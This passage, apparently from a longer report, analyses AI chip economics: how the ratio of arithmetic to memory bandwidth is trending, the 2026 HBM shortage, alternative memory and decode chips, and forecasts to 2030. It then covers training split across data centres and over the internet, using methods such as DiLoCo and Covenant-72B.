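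Small models also often depend on large ones for their training. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one's answers, which gives better results than training it on raw text alone. Even if small models did most of the work, developers might therefore still need a few very large ones, mainly for distillation.

DeepSeek used imitation in the other direction, to merge its four specialised versions of V4 into one model. It could have sold the four as separate products with a router in front, but it released only the merged model. Serving costs are a plausible reason, because a single model pools all the users and never has to reprocess a conversation after a hand-off. A single product is also simpler to sell and maintain, and it is unclear how much either reason mattered to the company.

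## Checking whether memory is falling further behind and what new chips would change

One large model and eight specialists came out equal on memory bandwidth, but the number of users either option needs depends on how many operations a chip can do in the time it takes to read one byte. An H100 working with 8-bit numbers can do 591 (1,979 trillion operations per second ÷ 3.35 trillion bytes per second). If this ratio doubles, every model needs twice as many users to keep the arithmetic units busy, which favours a few models with heavy traffic. If it halves, small operators and specialised models become more economical.

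Estimates of where the ratio is heading range from a steep rise to a fall, mostly because people measure different things.

### The argument from 1995

Wulf and McKee's paper on the memory wall, as Gholami and colleagues retell it, began with the time a processor spends fetching data. A processor keeps recently used data in a small, fast memory on the chip and fetches everything else from main memory. Suppose it finds 80% of its data on the chip and can do one operation per clock cycle. If each fetch of the other 20% takes more than five cycles, fetching takes more than one cycle per operation on average (0.2 × 5 = 1), and a faster processor would not speed up the work.

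Processors and memory were both improving exponentially, but processors were improving faster. Wulf and McKee wrote that "the difference between diverging exponentials also grows exponentially". Their prediction therefore depends on processors continuing to improve faster than memory.

### Why the growth figures disagree

Gholami and colleagues fitted trend lines to about 20 years of server chips, starting in 1998. Peak arithmetic speed rose about 60,000-fold, memory bandwidth 100-fold and the bandwidth of links between chips only 30-fold, though larger scale-up domains have made up for some of the lag in links. Ma and Patterson report a smaller gap for NVIDIA's chips between 2012 and 2022, when 64-bit arithmetic speed rose 80-fold and memory bandwidth 17-fold. Yuan and Long (2026), in *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips*, found almost the same ratio between arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth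 in the H100 and its successor, the B200.

Epoch AI estimates that the total memory bandwidth of AI chips shipped since 2022 has grown 4.1-fold a year, faster than total computing capacity, which has grown about 3.3-fold a year. The table converts all of these rates to growth over two years.

| Estimate | What it covers | Arithmetic | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gholami and colleagues | Server chips over 20 years | 3.0× | 1.6× |
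| Ma and Patterson | NVIDIA chips, 64-bit, 2012–2022 | 2.4× | 1.8× |
| Yuan and Long | H100 to B200, 8-bit | 2.3× | 2.3× |
| Epoch AI | All AI chips since 2022 | 10.9× | 16.8× |

Part of the disagreement comes from number formats. A chip does more operations per second on narrower numbers, so its peak speed jumps whenever the maker adds a narrower format, even though its memory moves no more bytes per second. Gholami and colleagues credit the switch from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic with more than a ten-fold gain in computing capability. Ma and Patterson avoid this problem by comparing only 64-bit speeds, but AI models hardly use 64-bit numbers.

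Counting operations per parameter instead of per byte removes the effect. With 16-bit numbers, an H100 does about 295 operations per byte read, and each parameter takes two bytes, so it does about 591 operations per parameter. With 8-bit numbers, it does 591 operations per byte and each parameter takes one byte, so the result is the same, but mixing formats does change it. Yuan and Long store parameters in 4 bits but calculate in 8, so the chip reads twice as many parameters per second as it would with 8-bit storage, and an H100 needs 148 users instead of the 295 in the earlier calculation.

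The trend also depends on which chip the comparison starts from. Pope thinks the ratio has been fairly stable since NVIDIA's A100 of 2020. NVIDIA rated the 80-gigabyte A100 at 624 trillion 8-bit operations a second and 2.04 TB/s, or 306 operations per byte. The later chips in Yuan and Long's list have ratios of 591 (H100), 412 (H200) and 584 (B200), and Google's seventh-generation TPU has 626. The ratio rose 1.9-fold from the A100 to the B200, in about four years, but did not rise from the H100 to the B200. The 1.9-fold rise matches Ma and Patterson's rates, whereas the rates from Gholami and colleagues would have given 3.5-fold.

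The ratio of arithmetic speed to memory bandwidth may be rising again. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists the B200, a Blackwell chip, at 9,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second and 8 TB/s of memory bandwidth, or 1,125 operations per byte. NVIDIA announced Rubin with 50,000 trillion operations a second, which at 19.2 TB/s is about 2,600 per byte. Rubin's peak speed depends on a data-compression feature, so the ratio will rise less for ordinary work, but Rubin probably still needs larger batches than Blackwell to keep its arithmetic units busy.

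Epoch AI's figures describe the world's whole stock of chips, which grows mainly because companies buy more of them. The stock's ratio of bandwidth to arithmetic speed can change without any new design, when buyers switch to chips with more bandwidth. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 and 43% more bandwidth, and Epoch AI assumes that its share of shipments in its product family rose from about 5% in the second quarter of 2024 to about 85% in early 2025. This can't explain the whole difference. If bandwidth grows 4.1-fold a year and arithmetic speed 3.3-fold, bandwidth per operation nearly doubles in three years, and no mainstream chip in Yuan and Long's list improves on the H100 by that much. Some of the gap probably comes from how Epoch AI built the two series. Both also count chips that have shipped but may not be running yet.

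The period has to match as well. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts growth in the computing power sold each quarter at about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Setting that beside the 4.1 would compare sales with a running total, over different years, and greatly exaggerate memory's gains.

Finally, chips rarely reach their rated speeds, and in Epoch AI's fit to the Kimi K2.5 benchmark runs, memory fell further short than arithmetic. The delivered ratio was up to about twice the rated one. Yuan and Long work from a different measurement, in which eight H100s running DeepSeek-R1 wrote 620 tokens a second:

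2 × 37 billion × 620 ÷ (8 × 989.5 trillion) = 0.6% of peak arithmetic

The same model used 20–25% on clusters of about a hundred chips or more. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) rates chips with an index that covers memory and links between chips as well as arithmetic. Li uses this index to estimate that the world's capacity to run agents is growing much faster than its capacity for arithmetic.

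To find out how many users one copy of a model needs, an analyst should use the ratio for the operator's own chip, with one number format throughout and delivered speeds where they exist. Growth in the whole stock of chips is the right figure for forecasting how many agents the world can run, but it is of very little use for judging whether a small operator can fill a large model. In the chip-level evidence, memory fell behind quickly until about 2022, then kept pace for a generation, and now seems to be falling behind again.

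### Shortage and prices in 2026

Memory has also become the most expensive part of an AI chip. Epoch AI estimates that HBM rose from 52% of the component cost of the leading American designs in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025 (60–67%, given uncertainty about the cost of HBM). *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030* (Matsuoka, 2026) gives a lower figure of 40–50% of an accelerator's parts cost.

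AI chips used more than 90% of the HBM made in 2025. By contrast, the four largest American designers of these chips used only about 11% of the world's most advanced logic wafers in 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). A designer who wants more arithmetic can outbid phone makers for wafers, but there are almost no buyers outside the AI industry to outbid for HBM.

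Forecasts of when the memory shortage will end vary. Epoch AI expected it to last through 2027, and *AI Has a Memory Problem*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, forecasts that it will last until at least 2027. New memory plants cost $15–20 billion and take several years to start up. SK hynix, one of the three HBM makers, expects the shortage to last until at least 2030, according to ServerNews' *SK Hynix* (2026). That date deserves less weight because SK hynix benefits when customers expect a long shortage and sign long contracts.

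In July, *HBM prices set to double in 2027* (Han, 2026) reported that HBM prices could more than double in 2027 because of demand for Rubin, the higher production cost of HBM4, and long-term agreements that tie up supply. The research firm TrendForce has since forecast that the average price will rise 121% that year, according to the Korean news report *내년 HBM 평균가격 121% 뛴다…GPU 업계 '12단→8단' 검토* (박, 2026).

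Ordinary memory is a less attractive alternative to HBM than it used to be. Ma and Patterson found that HBM's price per gigabyte rose 1.35-fold between 2023 and 2025, while the price of ordinary server memory fell by almost half between 2022 and 2025. They expect that pattern to return, but in the first quarter of 2026 contract prices for ordinary memory rose by about 90%, according to Matsuoka, because manufacturers had moved production to HBM and server products. By June, according to reports described in Chiang (2026), *DRAM price surge tests South Korean memory makers' HBM4 push*, SK hynix was slowing its conversion to HBM4 to make more ordinary memory. The two products compete for the same factories, so a shortage of one soon leads to a shortage of the other.

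Chip designers are responding by considering smaller stacks. TrendForce expects them to look first at stacks with 8 memory layers instead of 12. A stack's bandwidth depends on its connections to the processor, so removing layers should reduce capacity but not bandwidth. If each Rubin chip had 192 GB instead of 288 GB, a rack of 72 chips would have 13.8 TB instead of 20.7 TB. Kimi K3's parameters, which take up 1.4 TB, would still fit easily, but the rack could hold only about 4,000 conversations of 100,000 tokens instead of 6,200, assuming the same cache size as Kimi K2.6.

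Expensive memory generally favours shared models. Every parameter takes up memory whether one user needs it or a thousand do, so the extra cost per user of running a model with few users rises with the price of HBM.

### HBM4 and HBM4E

The bandwidth of an HBM stack is the number of data pins times the speed of each pin. HBM4 has twice as many pins as HBM3E and runs each one slightly slower. Ma and Patterson list these maximum figures:

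| Generation | Year | Bandwidth per stack | Largest stack | NVIDIA chip (stacks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | 2013 | 128 GB/s | 4 GB | none |
| HBM2 | 2016 | 307 GB/s | 8 GB | V100 (4) |
| HBM2E | 2019 | 461 GB/s | 24 GB | A100 (5) |
| HBM3 | 2022 | 819 GB/s | 24 GB | H100 (5) |
| HBM3E | 2023 | 1,254 GB/s | 48 GB | Blackwell (8) |
| HBM4 | 2026 | 2,048 GB/s | 64 GB | Rubin (8) |

Products don't always match these figures. At 6.4 gigabits per pin, an HBM4 stack provides 1,638 GB/s. Rubin's 19.2 TB/s works out to 2,400 GB/s from each of its eight stacks, or about 9.4 gigabits per pin. Matsuoka's forecasts use 16 TB/s for Rubin.

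Rubin has 5.7 times the H100's bandwidth. Faster stacks account for a factor of 3.6, and going from five stacks to eight accounts for the other 1.6. The gain from extra stacks will be hard to repeat, because today's chips connect to memory along the edges of the processor, where space is limited.

HBM4 is shipping in Rubin. TrendForce expects production of its successor, HBM4E, to grow gradually from the second half of 2027. Faster HBM lets a rack read a larger model in the same time. If arithmetic speed grows even more than memory bandwidth, as it seems to in Rubin, each model also needs more users. Both effects favour large shared models.

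### Chips with fast memory inside

Groq and Cerebras sell chips that hold parameters in SRAM, very fast memory built in among the arithmetic units. Yuan and Long calculate ratios of 9 and 6 operations per byte for these chips, so one or two users are enough to keep the arithmetic units busy on a model that uses all its parameters for every token. Batching then hardly matters, so a large operator loses its main advantage.

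The drawback of these chips is their small memory capacity. A Groq chip holds 0.23 GB, and a Cerebras wafer, a single chip the size of a dinner plate, holds 44 GB. DeepSeek-R1 takes up about 400 GB in 4-bit form, so it would need about 1,700 Groq chips or nine wafers. One of the 125-billion-parameter specialists from the eight-way comparison needs about 270 Groq chips or two wafers, and a model with 8 billion parameters needs 18 chips or a tenth of a wafer. These chips therefore suit small specialised models whose users will pay for speed. Ma and Patterson point out that both companies later had to add external memory.

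*Rethinking Heterogeneous System Disaggregation for Subquadratic Attention* (2026) describes SambaNova's SN40L chip as having SRAM in front of HBM, with a large pool of ordinary memory behind both, so that many complete "expert" models stay available. Of the chips on sale, this one fits a collection of specialised models best. Eight ordinary memory modules at 51 GB/s each could copy a 62.5 GB specialised model into fast memory in about 0.15 seconds, which is acceptable when a conversation starts but far too slow to repeat for every token.

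### Cheap chips for decode

Yuan and Long argue that operators with few users need a chip with much less arithmetic capacity and a much larger amount of ordinary memory. Their example is the HTX-301, which the Taiwanese company Skymizer announced in April 2026. Each chip does 3.68 trillion 16-bit operations a second and reads 102 GB/s, or 36 operations per byte. The chip uses neither HBM nor advanced manufacturing, and one card with eight chips and 512 GB of memory can hold all of DeepSeek-R1.

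| System running DeepSeek-R1 | Users at once | Price | Cost per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| One eight-chip HTX-301 card | 1 | $19,000 | $20 |
| Four four-chip HTX-301 cards | 2 | $28,000 | $12 |
| Eight H100s | 16 | $350,000 | $21 |
| 96 H100s | thousands | about $4 million | $0.26 |

The numbers for the card are vendor claims. Skymizer's staff helped Yuan and Long with the configurations, parts prices and capabilities, and one of the two works at ByteFuture. The speeds are at least physically plausible. At its rated 819 GB/s, the eight-chip card can read the 18.5 GB of active parameters for a single user's token in 23 milliseconds, or 44 tokens a second. Yuan and Long estimate 16, so they assume the card reaches only 36% of its rated bandwidth.

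The price is less certain. At $20 per gigabyte, memory makes up more than $10,000 of the card's $18,000 parts cost. If ordinary memory doubled in price, the parts would cost about $28,000, so the claim that the card needs nothing in short supply is hard to accept. Yuan and Long themselves report that Apple withdrew the 128, 256 and 512 GB versions of its Mac Studio computer during this year's memory shortage.

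The card is also slow at reading prompts, a step called prefill. Prefilling 8,000 tokens takes about 590 trillion operations, or 20 seconds at the card's full speed of 29 trillion a second. Prefilling a 100,000-token agent session takes over four minutes. Yuan and Long suggest pairing the cards with a GPU that handles prefill. NVIDIA has announced a chip for prefill, Rubin CPX, which *Should You Split Decode?* (2026) lists with 128 GB of cheaper graphics memory and 30,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second.

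Moonshot sells Kimi K2.6's output at $4 per million tokens, so anyone free to use a shared service has little reason to buy such a card. The buyers would be organisations that have to keep data in-house or can't rely on a foreign provider. If the claims hold up, cheap decode chips would let many more organisations run their own copies of the same large open-weight models, but wouldn't give anyone a reason to train more specialised ones.

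### Flash memory and stacked chips

High-bandwidth flash is still a proposal. It came from the storage company SanDisk, and SK hynix has joined the effort. Manufacturers would stack flash, the memory in phones and solid-state drives, as they stack HBM. In Ma and Patterson's comparison, one stack holds 512 GB, against 48 GB for HBM, with the same read bandwidth of 1,638 GB/s. Flash wears out with repeated writing, so it could hold parameters, which don't change during serving, but not KV caches. Reads also take microseconds to start, compared with 10 to 100 nanoseconds for HBM.

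*Beyond Capacity* (2026) proposes a chip with two stacks of each kind, for a total of 1,072 GB, against 96 GB with four HBM stacks. No public price exists, so the paper gives the gain in capacity for the same money as a formula:

G = 44.67 ÷ (2 + 2r + δ)

where r is the price of a flash stack relative to an HBM stack, and δ is the extra cost of putting the parts together, also measured in HBM stacks. If the prices are equal and δ is zero, the gain is about 11-fold. Flash would have to cost 21 times as much as HBM to lose its advantage. The comparison uses small 24 GB HBM stacks, though, and with 48 GB stacks the gain at equal prices falls to about 6-fold.

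Ma and Patterson expect the extra capacity to allow much bigger mixture-of-experts models, but the time needed to read the parameters limits this more than they suggest. Two flash stacks would read DeepSeek-V3's 336 GB, at half a byte per parameter, in about 100 milliseconds. A batch of a hundred or more users needs almost all the parameters at every step, so each user would get fewer than ten tokens a second. A single user needs only the active parameters, which take 6 milliseconds to read. A giant model on flash would therefore run well for a handful of users, or for many users spread over enough chips. The same two stacks could also hold sixteen of the 62.5 GB specialists at once, which would help a small company whose specialists are each idle most of the day.

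Another approach puts the arithmetic directly under or on top of the memory, mainly to reduce the energy needed to move data. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) cites figures for an older manufacturing process, in which fetching 64 bits from memory outside the chip takes 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules and an operation on those bits takes a few. Vertical connections are short, and designers can fit far more of them between stacked layers than along a chip's edge.

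Ma and Patterson describe two versions. The first adds arithmetic to the bottom layer of an HBM stack, which leaves bandwidth unchanged but cuts power by a factor of two to three. The second is a custom design with more connections, which also raises bandwidth. Heat is the main obstacle because a stack has less surface to cool. One remedy is to run the arithmetic slowly, which decode can tolerate. Early chips exist, and *Should You Split Decode?* cites a 2026 conference paper on one called Raptor. The conference paper's title calls Raptor the first accelerator of this kind for generative AI.

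Stacking would lower the break-even batch. Ma and Patterson estimate that designs with arithmetic on a separate die near the memory would provide two to five times the usual bandwidth per watt. A chip with the H100's arithmetic and two to five times its bandwidth would need about 60 to 150 users instead of 295, which would help small operators and specialised models.

### Compressing parameters and caches

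Compression needs no new hardware. Compressing the model's parameters reduces the data read once for the whole batch, which helps operators with few users most. Compressing the caches reduces the data read separately for each user, which makes up most of the memory traffic in a large batch.

The table shows the difference for Kimi K2.6 as memory time per user on a decode server. It uses Epoch AI's figures for a 1,000-token answer, which are 868 milliseconds of parameter reading shared between users and 0.5 milliseconds of cache reading for each user.

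| | Batch of 100 | Batch of 1,000 | Small batch's disadvantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 9.2 ms | 1.4 ms | 6.7× |
| Parameters half the size | 4.8 ms | 0.93 ms | 5.2× |
| Caches half the size | 8.9 ms | 1.1 ms | 8.0× |

So compressing parameters narrows the gap between small and large operators, and compressing caches widens it, even though both make everyone's tokens cheaper.

Neither the parameters nor the caches can keep shrinking indefinitely. Gholami and colleagues report that models lose little accuracy with 4-bit parameters but that going lower is much harder, and Kimi's parameters are already at 4 bits. Caches have shrunk mostly through changes to attention. In Patel and Singh's calculations, the cache for a 128,000-token conversation takes 68.7 GB with Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter model and 17.2 GB with the slightly larger Llama 3 model, in which groups of attention heads share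 cache entries. Matsuoka notes that the best methods for rounding the cached numbers are already close to the theoretical limit.

### Forecasts to 2030

Matsuoka, a supercomputing researcher at Japan's RIKEN institute, bases an industry forecast on the cost of reading a petabyte from memory, which is equal to 2,000 full reads of Kimi K2.6's parameters. On an H100 that is already paid off, this costs about $0.054, which covers power and operations. A company that buys new Blackwell chips in 2026 pays about $0.174, or 3.2 times as much. Matsuoka expects the gap to narrow to 1.9-fold in 2027 and then widen again, to about three-fold if HBM prices return to normal in 2028 and more than four-fold if the shortage lasts until 2030.

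Old chips have small memories, so they are cheapest for models of up to about 100–200 GB, while the largest mixture-of-experts models need new chips. Matsuoka therefore expects a small premium tier of frontier models and a mass market of good-enough open models on older hardware. The mass market would consist mostly of many copies of general-purpose models.

The July 2026 forecast has five scenarios:

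| Scenario | Probability | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Rotating landlords | 25% | Firms that own older, paid-off chips set prices, and AI companies rent from them |
| Crash | 25% | Demand grows too slowly to pay for new data centres, and a memory glut follows |
| Demand absorbs the supply | 20% | Use by agents grows at least 2.5-fold a year and fills every chip |
| Value moves to the surrounding system | 18% | Models become interchangeable, and profits go to routing, with top models kept for hard requests |
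| Geopolitical split | 12% | Export controls spread to models, and much of the world standardises on Chinese open ones |

These probabilities are one expert's judgement. Matsuoka raised the probability of the crash scenario from 15% to 30% over several revisions, then lowered it to 25%. Matsuoka also treats the geopolitical split as something that could happen within the other scenarios. The model behind the probabilities assumes that the bytes read per token fall 30% a year, in which case new data centres pay for themselves only if token use roughly doubles every year for four years. If compression is nearing its limits and the fall is only 15% a year, 1.6-fold annual growth is enough.

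Matsuoka also thought that companies had begun to ration tokens in the second quarter of 2026, which would make earlier growth figures misleading. Google's API traffic grew by nearly half between its second-quarter earnings call and late October. At that pace it would grow more than four-fold in a year, well above the threshold. But this is only one company, and Matsuoka asks for two quarters of data and for growth in dollars as well as tokens.

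## Judging whether training can be split between data centres

Serving a large model requires fast links only among the chips that hold one copy. Training also requires links between copies, because every copy must apply the same parameter updates. Whether a developer can split training between sites depends on how much data the sites have to exchange and how often.

### What chips exchange at every step

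In a training step, the chips run a batch of text forward through the layers and measure how badly the model predicted each next token. They then work backwards through the layers to calculate how a small change to each parameter would affect the error. The results form the gradient, which has one number per parameter. A formula called the optimiser uses the gradient to update the parameters before the next step begins.

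Training batches are very large. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts DeepSeek-V3's batch size at 63 million tokens. Developers therefore run many copies of the model and give each a share of the batch, a method called data parallelism. Each copy computes a different gradient, and the chips have to average the gradients before any copy can take the next step.

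Suppose a developer trains a model of one trillion parameters at two sites, using two bytes for each number in the gradient. At every step, each site has to send the other 2 TB, or 16 terabits, which takes 160 seconds over a 100-gigabit-per-second link. If training took about 235,000 steps, as DeepSeek-V3's did by Epoch AI's count, the exchanges alone would take 435 days. Epoch AI calculates that training a model of DeepSeek-V3's size this way over home connections of 60 megabits per second would take about 5,000 years.

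Bandwidth isn't the only reason to keep training at one site. *Agora* (2026), a paper on training over the internet, points out that ordinary training also assumes identical chips and a stable pool of reliable hardware owned by one operator.

### Which traffic can leave the building

A developer with two sites could also split a single copy of the model, giving each site half the layers or half the experts in every layer. The table shows estimated traffic for DeepSeek-V3, assuming that each number takes two bytes, that half of each token's experts are at the other site, and that the backward pass generates as much traffic as the forward pass. The model has 61 layers, uses eight experts per token and represents each token as a list of about 7,000 numbers.

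| What the two sites divide | Data each way, per step | Time at 100 gigabits a second |
|---|---|---|
| The batch (each site has a full copy) | 1.3 TB | 107 seconds |
| The layers | 0.9 TB | 71 seconds |
| The experts in every layer | 430 TB | 9.6 hours |

Experts that exchange data at every layer therefore have to stay close together, for the same reason that they should share a rack in serving. Dividing the batch and dividing the layers create about the same amount of traffic here, but the gradient traffic from dividing the batch grows with the number of parameters, while the traffic between layers grows with the number of tokens in the batch.

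*ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's training jobs of more than 100,000 GPUs, which have run across several buildings since Llama 4. Llama 3 used 16,000 GPUs in one building. Meta puts different copies of the model in different buildings and different groups of layers in different zones, which are sections of a building's network. Expert traffic never leaves a zone. Only 11.3% of all traffic crosses between buildings, over links with a third to an eighth of the capacity available inside.

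Giving each data centre a full copy of the model suits the slowest links partly because the chips can exchange data while they compute. The backward pass finishes the last layer first, so the chips can start averaging that layer's gradient across copies while they work on the other layers. Li and colleagues find that using copies works better for dense models, while splitting the model by layers becomes better as a mixture of experts gains experts and its gradients grow.

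### Buying enough fibre

The 160 seconds in the example depend on the link's capacity and very little on distance. Light takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres through fibre, which is negligible in a step lasting many seconds. If a step takes 20 seconds and the exchange overlaps with the computation, a trillion-parameter model needs a link of 800 gigabits a second (16 terabits ÷ 20 seconds).

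That is about what one wavelength of light can carry, and a fibre carries many wavelengths at once. In *A Link Budget for Learning*, Reddy (2026) simulated a 1,000-kilometre link and found that one wavelength delivers 52 billion 16-bit values a second, enough to send a full trillion-parameter gradient in 19 seconds. A company with its own fibre can therefore train one model at distant sites without changing its training method.

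Companies already split training between data centres, mainly because few places can supply enough electricity for the largest clusters. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) lists GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 as models trained across several data centres, though the distances aren't public. SemiAnalysis reports that Google was connecting sites around Council Bluffs and Omaha, some 15 to 50 miles apart, with high-bandwidth fibre. NVIDIA trained its 340-billion-parameter Nemotron-4 on 3,072 GPUs divided between two data centres about 1,000 kilometres apart, and kept over 96% of the speed it got at one site. That is a small cluster by current standards, and a larger one would finish each step sooner and so need proportionally more fibre.

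Distance does add work. Meta is preparing for regions more than 200 kilometres apart, and tested its software over spools of up to 500 kilometres of fibre. Better choices about what to send between buildings, and when, made training up to 65% faster than it was with Meta's production settings. Li and colleagues considered only techniques that leave the mathematics of training unchanged, because other techniques would make it harder for the model's developers to find the cause of a problem. A frontier company that can afford the fibre has the same reason to avoid the approximate methods described below.

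### Exchanging less often

Low-communication training suits developers who can't get that much fibre. Google DeepMind researchers introduced the best-known version, DiLoCo (for "distributed low-communication"), in 2023. It works in rounds:

1. Every site starts from the same parameters, θ.
2. Each site trains alone for H steps on its own text, using an ordinary optimiser, and ends with slightly different parameters, θₘ.
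3. Each site calculates how far it has moved, Δₘ = θ − θₘ, compresses the result and sends it.
4. A central server, or the sites themselves, average the M differences: Δ = (Δ₁ + … + Δ_M) ÷ M.
5. A second, "outer" optimiser treats Δ as if it were a gradient and updates the shared parameters.
6. Every site receives the new θ and starts the next round.

The outer optimiser usually has momentum, meaning that it remembers the direction of earlier rounds. With v for that memory, μ for how much of it to keep and α for the step size, the update is

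v_new = μ × v + Δ

θ_new = θ − α × (Δ + μ × v_new)

If a parameter starts a round at 1.00 and two sites move it to 0.90 and 0.96, the differences are 0.10 and 0.04, and their average, Δ, is 0.07. With α = 1 and no momentum, the new value is 0.93, the plain average of the two sites' values. If v is 0.06 from earlier rounds and μ is 0.5, v_new is 0.10 and the parameter moves by 0.12, to 0.88. The step is longer because earlier rounds moved the parameter in the same direction. The DiLoCo researchers found that momentum gave much better models than plain averaging.

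Later versions remove the pauses. Streaming DiLoCo (2025) cuts the model into fragments and exchanges them one after another while training continues. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which the sites also don't wait for one another. A central program collects fragments from whichever sites are ready and gives more weight to sites that have processed more text. A site that drops out catches up when it returns. In the experiments, the model has 24 fragments and each site exchanges one per step, so every parameter is exchanged once every 24 steps.

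### The trillion-parameter example again

The table applies published settings to the trillion-parameter model and the 100-gigabit link. Nobody has published a run of that size with these methods, so the figures show only what the link would have to carry.

| Method | Steps between exchanges | Bits per parameter | Each site sends | Time | Average per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1 | 16 | 2 TB | 160 s | 160 s |
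| DiLoCo (2023) | 500 | 16 | 2 TB | 160 s | 0.3 s |
| Decoupled DiLoCo | 24 | 4 | 500 GB | 40 s | 1.7 s |
| Covenant-72B | 30 | 0.22 | 27 GB | 2.2 s | 0.07 s |

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that volunteers trained over the internet, and the last row uses its settings. Each site sends only the 64 largest values out of every 4,096. Each value takes 2 bits, plus 12 bits to record its position, so the average is 64 × 14 ÷ 4,096, or about 0.22 bits per parameter. The site keeps the values it didn't send and adds most of what they contain to the next round's difference, so small changes are delayed but mostly not lost.

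Lidin and colleagues call this a 146-fold compression relative to 32-bit numbers, which is 73-fold relative to the 16-bit numbers in the example. Compression ratios are hard to interpret without knowing the starting format, and some authors also multiply the ratio by the saving from less frequent exchanges.

When Douillard and colleagues used simple rounding to reduce the differences to 4 bits, a 2-billion-parameter model's error on unseen text rose by 0.09%, but it rose by 32% at 2 bits and by 83% at 1 bit. Covenant-72B can use 2 bits because it sends only the largest values and carries the rest forward. In November 2026, Reddy reported that a tiny network trained to completion needed about 5 bits, while 1 bit was enough for a 70-million-parameter language model early in its training. No one has yet measured how many bits a large model needs late in training.

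Reddy also found that rounding errors can build up over time, so a short test can make a flawed scheme look safe. With 4-bit rounding, the tiny network's error was 1.8% worse than with a perfect link after 40 rounds and 86% worse after 640. The gap grew because the central server kept an exact copy of the parameters while the sites applied rounded updates, so their copies drifted apart. When the server applied the same rounded update as the sites, the extra error disappeared.

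### What splitting costs in quality

In the largest comparison by Douillard and colleagues, a 5-billion-parameter model trained by eight separate groups of chips averaged 69.8 on text benchmarks and 58.8 on image benchmarks, compared with 70.1 and 58.7 for ordinary training. Results were similarly close for dense models of up to 9 billion parameters and for a mixture of experts with 2.8 billion active parameters, although each group could balance the work among experts only within its own copy of the model. After further training as an assistant, the split model scored lower on a knowledge test (18.6 against 21.4) and much higher on mathematics (35.4 against 23.8), but differences that large in both directions are probably mostly noise.

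Douillard reports that a 12-billion-parameter model trained across four American regions more than 20 times faster than it would have with ordinary synchronisation. The announcement also gives average benchmark scores of 64.1% for split training and 64.4% for ordinary training, but these seem to belong to the 5-billion-parameter model, whose scores also average 64.4%. The four-region run therefore shows that the method is fast over ordinary links but gives little evidence about the quality of the trained model.

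Model quality falls as the number of sites grows. Epoch AI interprets earlier DiLoCo results as showing that going from one site to eight reduces quality as much as cutting the training computation by a factor of 1.5. If every further eight-fold increase had the same effect, 10,000 sites would need about six times the computation of a single site (1.5 to the power 4.4), but this estimate extrapolates far beyond eight sites.

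Part of the reason is that sites training on different text move the parameters in nearly unrelated directions, so the average of M movements is only about 1/√M as long as each one, or 35% for eight sites. Douillard and colleagues average the lengths and the directions separately, which restores the size of the step. With 16 sites and a 2-billion-parameter model, this raised the average text score from 52.7 to 54.5 and the average image score from 28.2 to 33.6. Ordinary training still did better, at 55.1 and 38.2. At eight sites, the gap closed when the researchers trained on 10 to 50 times as much text.

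Chip failures give large companies another reason to want these methods. If a million chips each fail about once a year, one fails about every half-minute, and in ordinary training one failure stops everything. From a simulation of 1.2 million chips, Douillard and colleagues estimate that eight independent groups would spend 88% of their time on useful work. The announcement compares this with 27% for ordinary training, but that figure is for a system that can't continue without its failed chips. A system that can, like Google's, would reach 58%.

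### Training over the public internet

Covenant-72B is the largest published run of this kind. Anyone with eight of NVIDIA's B200 chips could join, and a blockchain system rewarded contributors whose updates improved the model on test data. Up to 20 contributors took part in each round (16.9 on average), and at least 70 took part over the whole run. Each trained alone for 20 minutes, or 30 steps, before exchanging updates.

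Lidin and colleagues report that an exchange took 70 seconds with each contributor limited to 500 megabits a second for downloads and 110 for uploads, so the chips were busy 94.5% of the time. These numbers are inconsistent. At 0.22 bits per parameter, one update is about 2 GB. Under the stated limits, uploading it takes 143 seconds, and downloading the updates of the 19 other contributors takes ten minutes. The 70 seconds would be roughly right if the limits applied to each of a contributor's eight chips. If they applied to the whole contributor, the chips would be busy at most two-thirds of the time. The method works either way, but it may need several times the reported bandwidth.

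The benchmark results below all come from Lidin and colleagues' own tests. HellaSwag tests everyday common sense, and MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exam questions on which guessing scores 25%.

| Model | Parameters | Training text (tokens) | Trained | HellaSwag | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | over the internet | 70.3 | 32.7 |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | over the internet | 63.7 | 24.2 |
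| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | over the internet | 80.6 | 67.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 7 billion | 2 trillion | in one cluster | 76.2 | 41.7 |
| LLM360 K2 | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | in one cluster | 82.9 | 65.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | 70 billion | 2 trillion | in one cluster | 84.3 | 65.6 |

Covenant-72B matches K2 and Llama 2, two centrally trained models of similar size, on exam questions and trails them slightly on common sense, though it was trained on less text. After training as a chat assistant, it scored higher than K2 on following instructions (64.7 against 45.5) but lower on school mathematics (63.9 against 79.0). The comparison isn't controlled, because the models learned from different data and Llama 2 dates from 2023. Still, it suggests that a good model of this size can be trained over slow links.

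INTELLECT-1, from the company Prime Intellect, shows how much the method has improved. Its contributors exchanged updates only every 100 steps, but their chips still spent 18% of their time waiting, and the model was a seventh of the size.

### How far internet training lags the frontier

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet had used about a thousandth of the computation used to train the biggest models of the time, such as xAI's Grok 4. Internet runs had been growing about 20-fold a year since 2020, and frontier runs about 5-fold. If both trends held, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years, around the middle of 2031.

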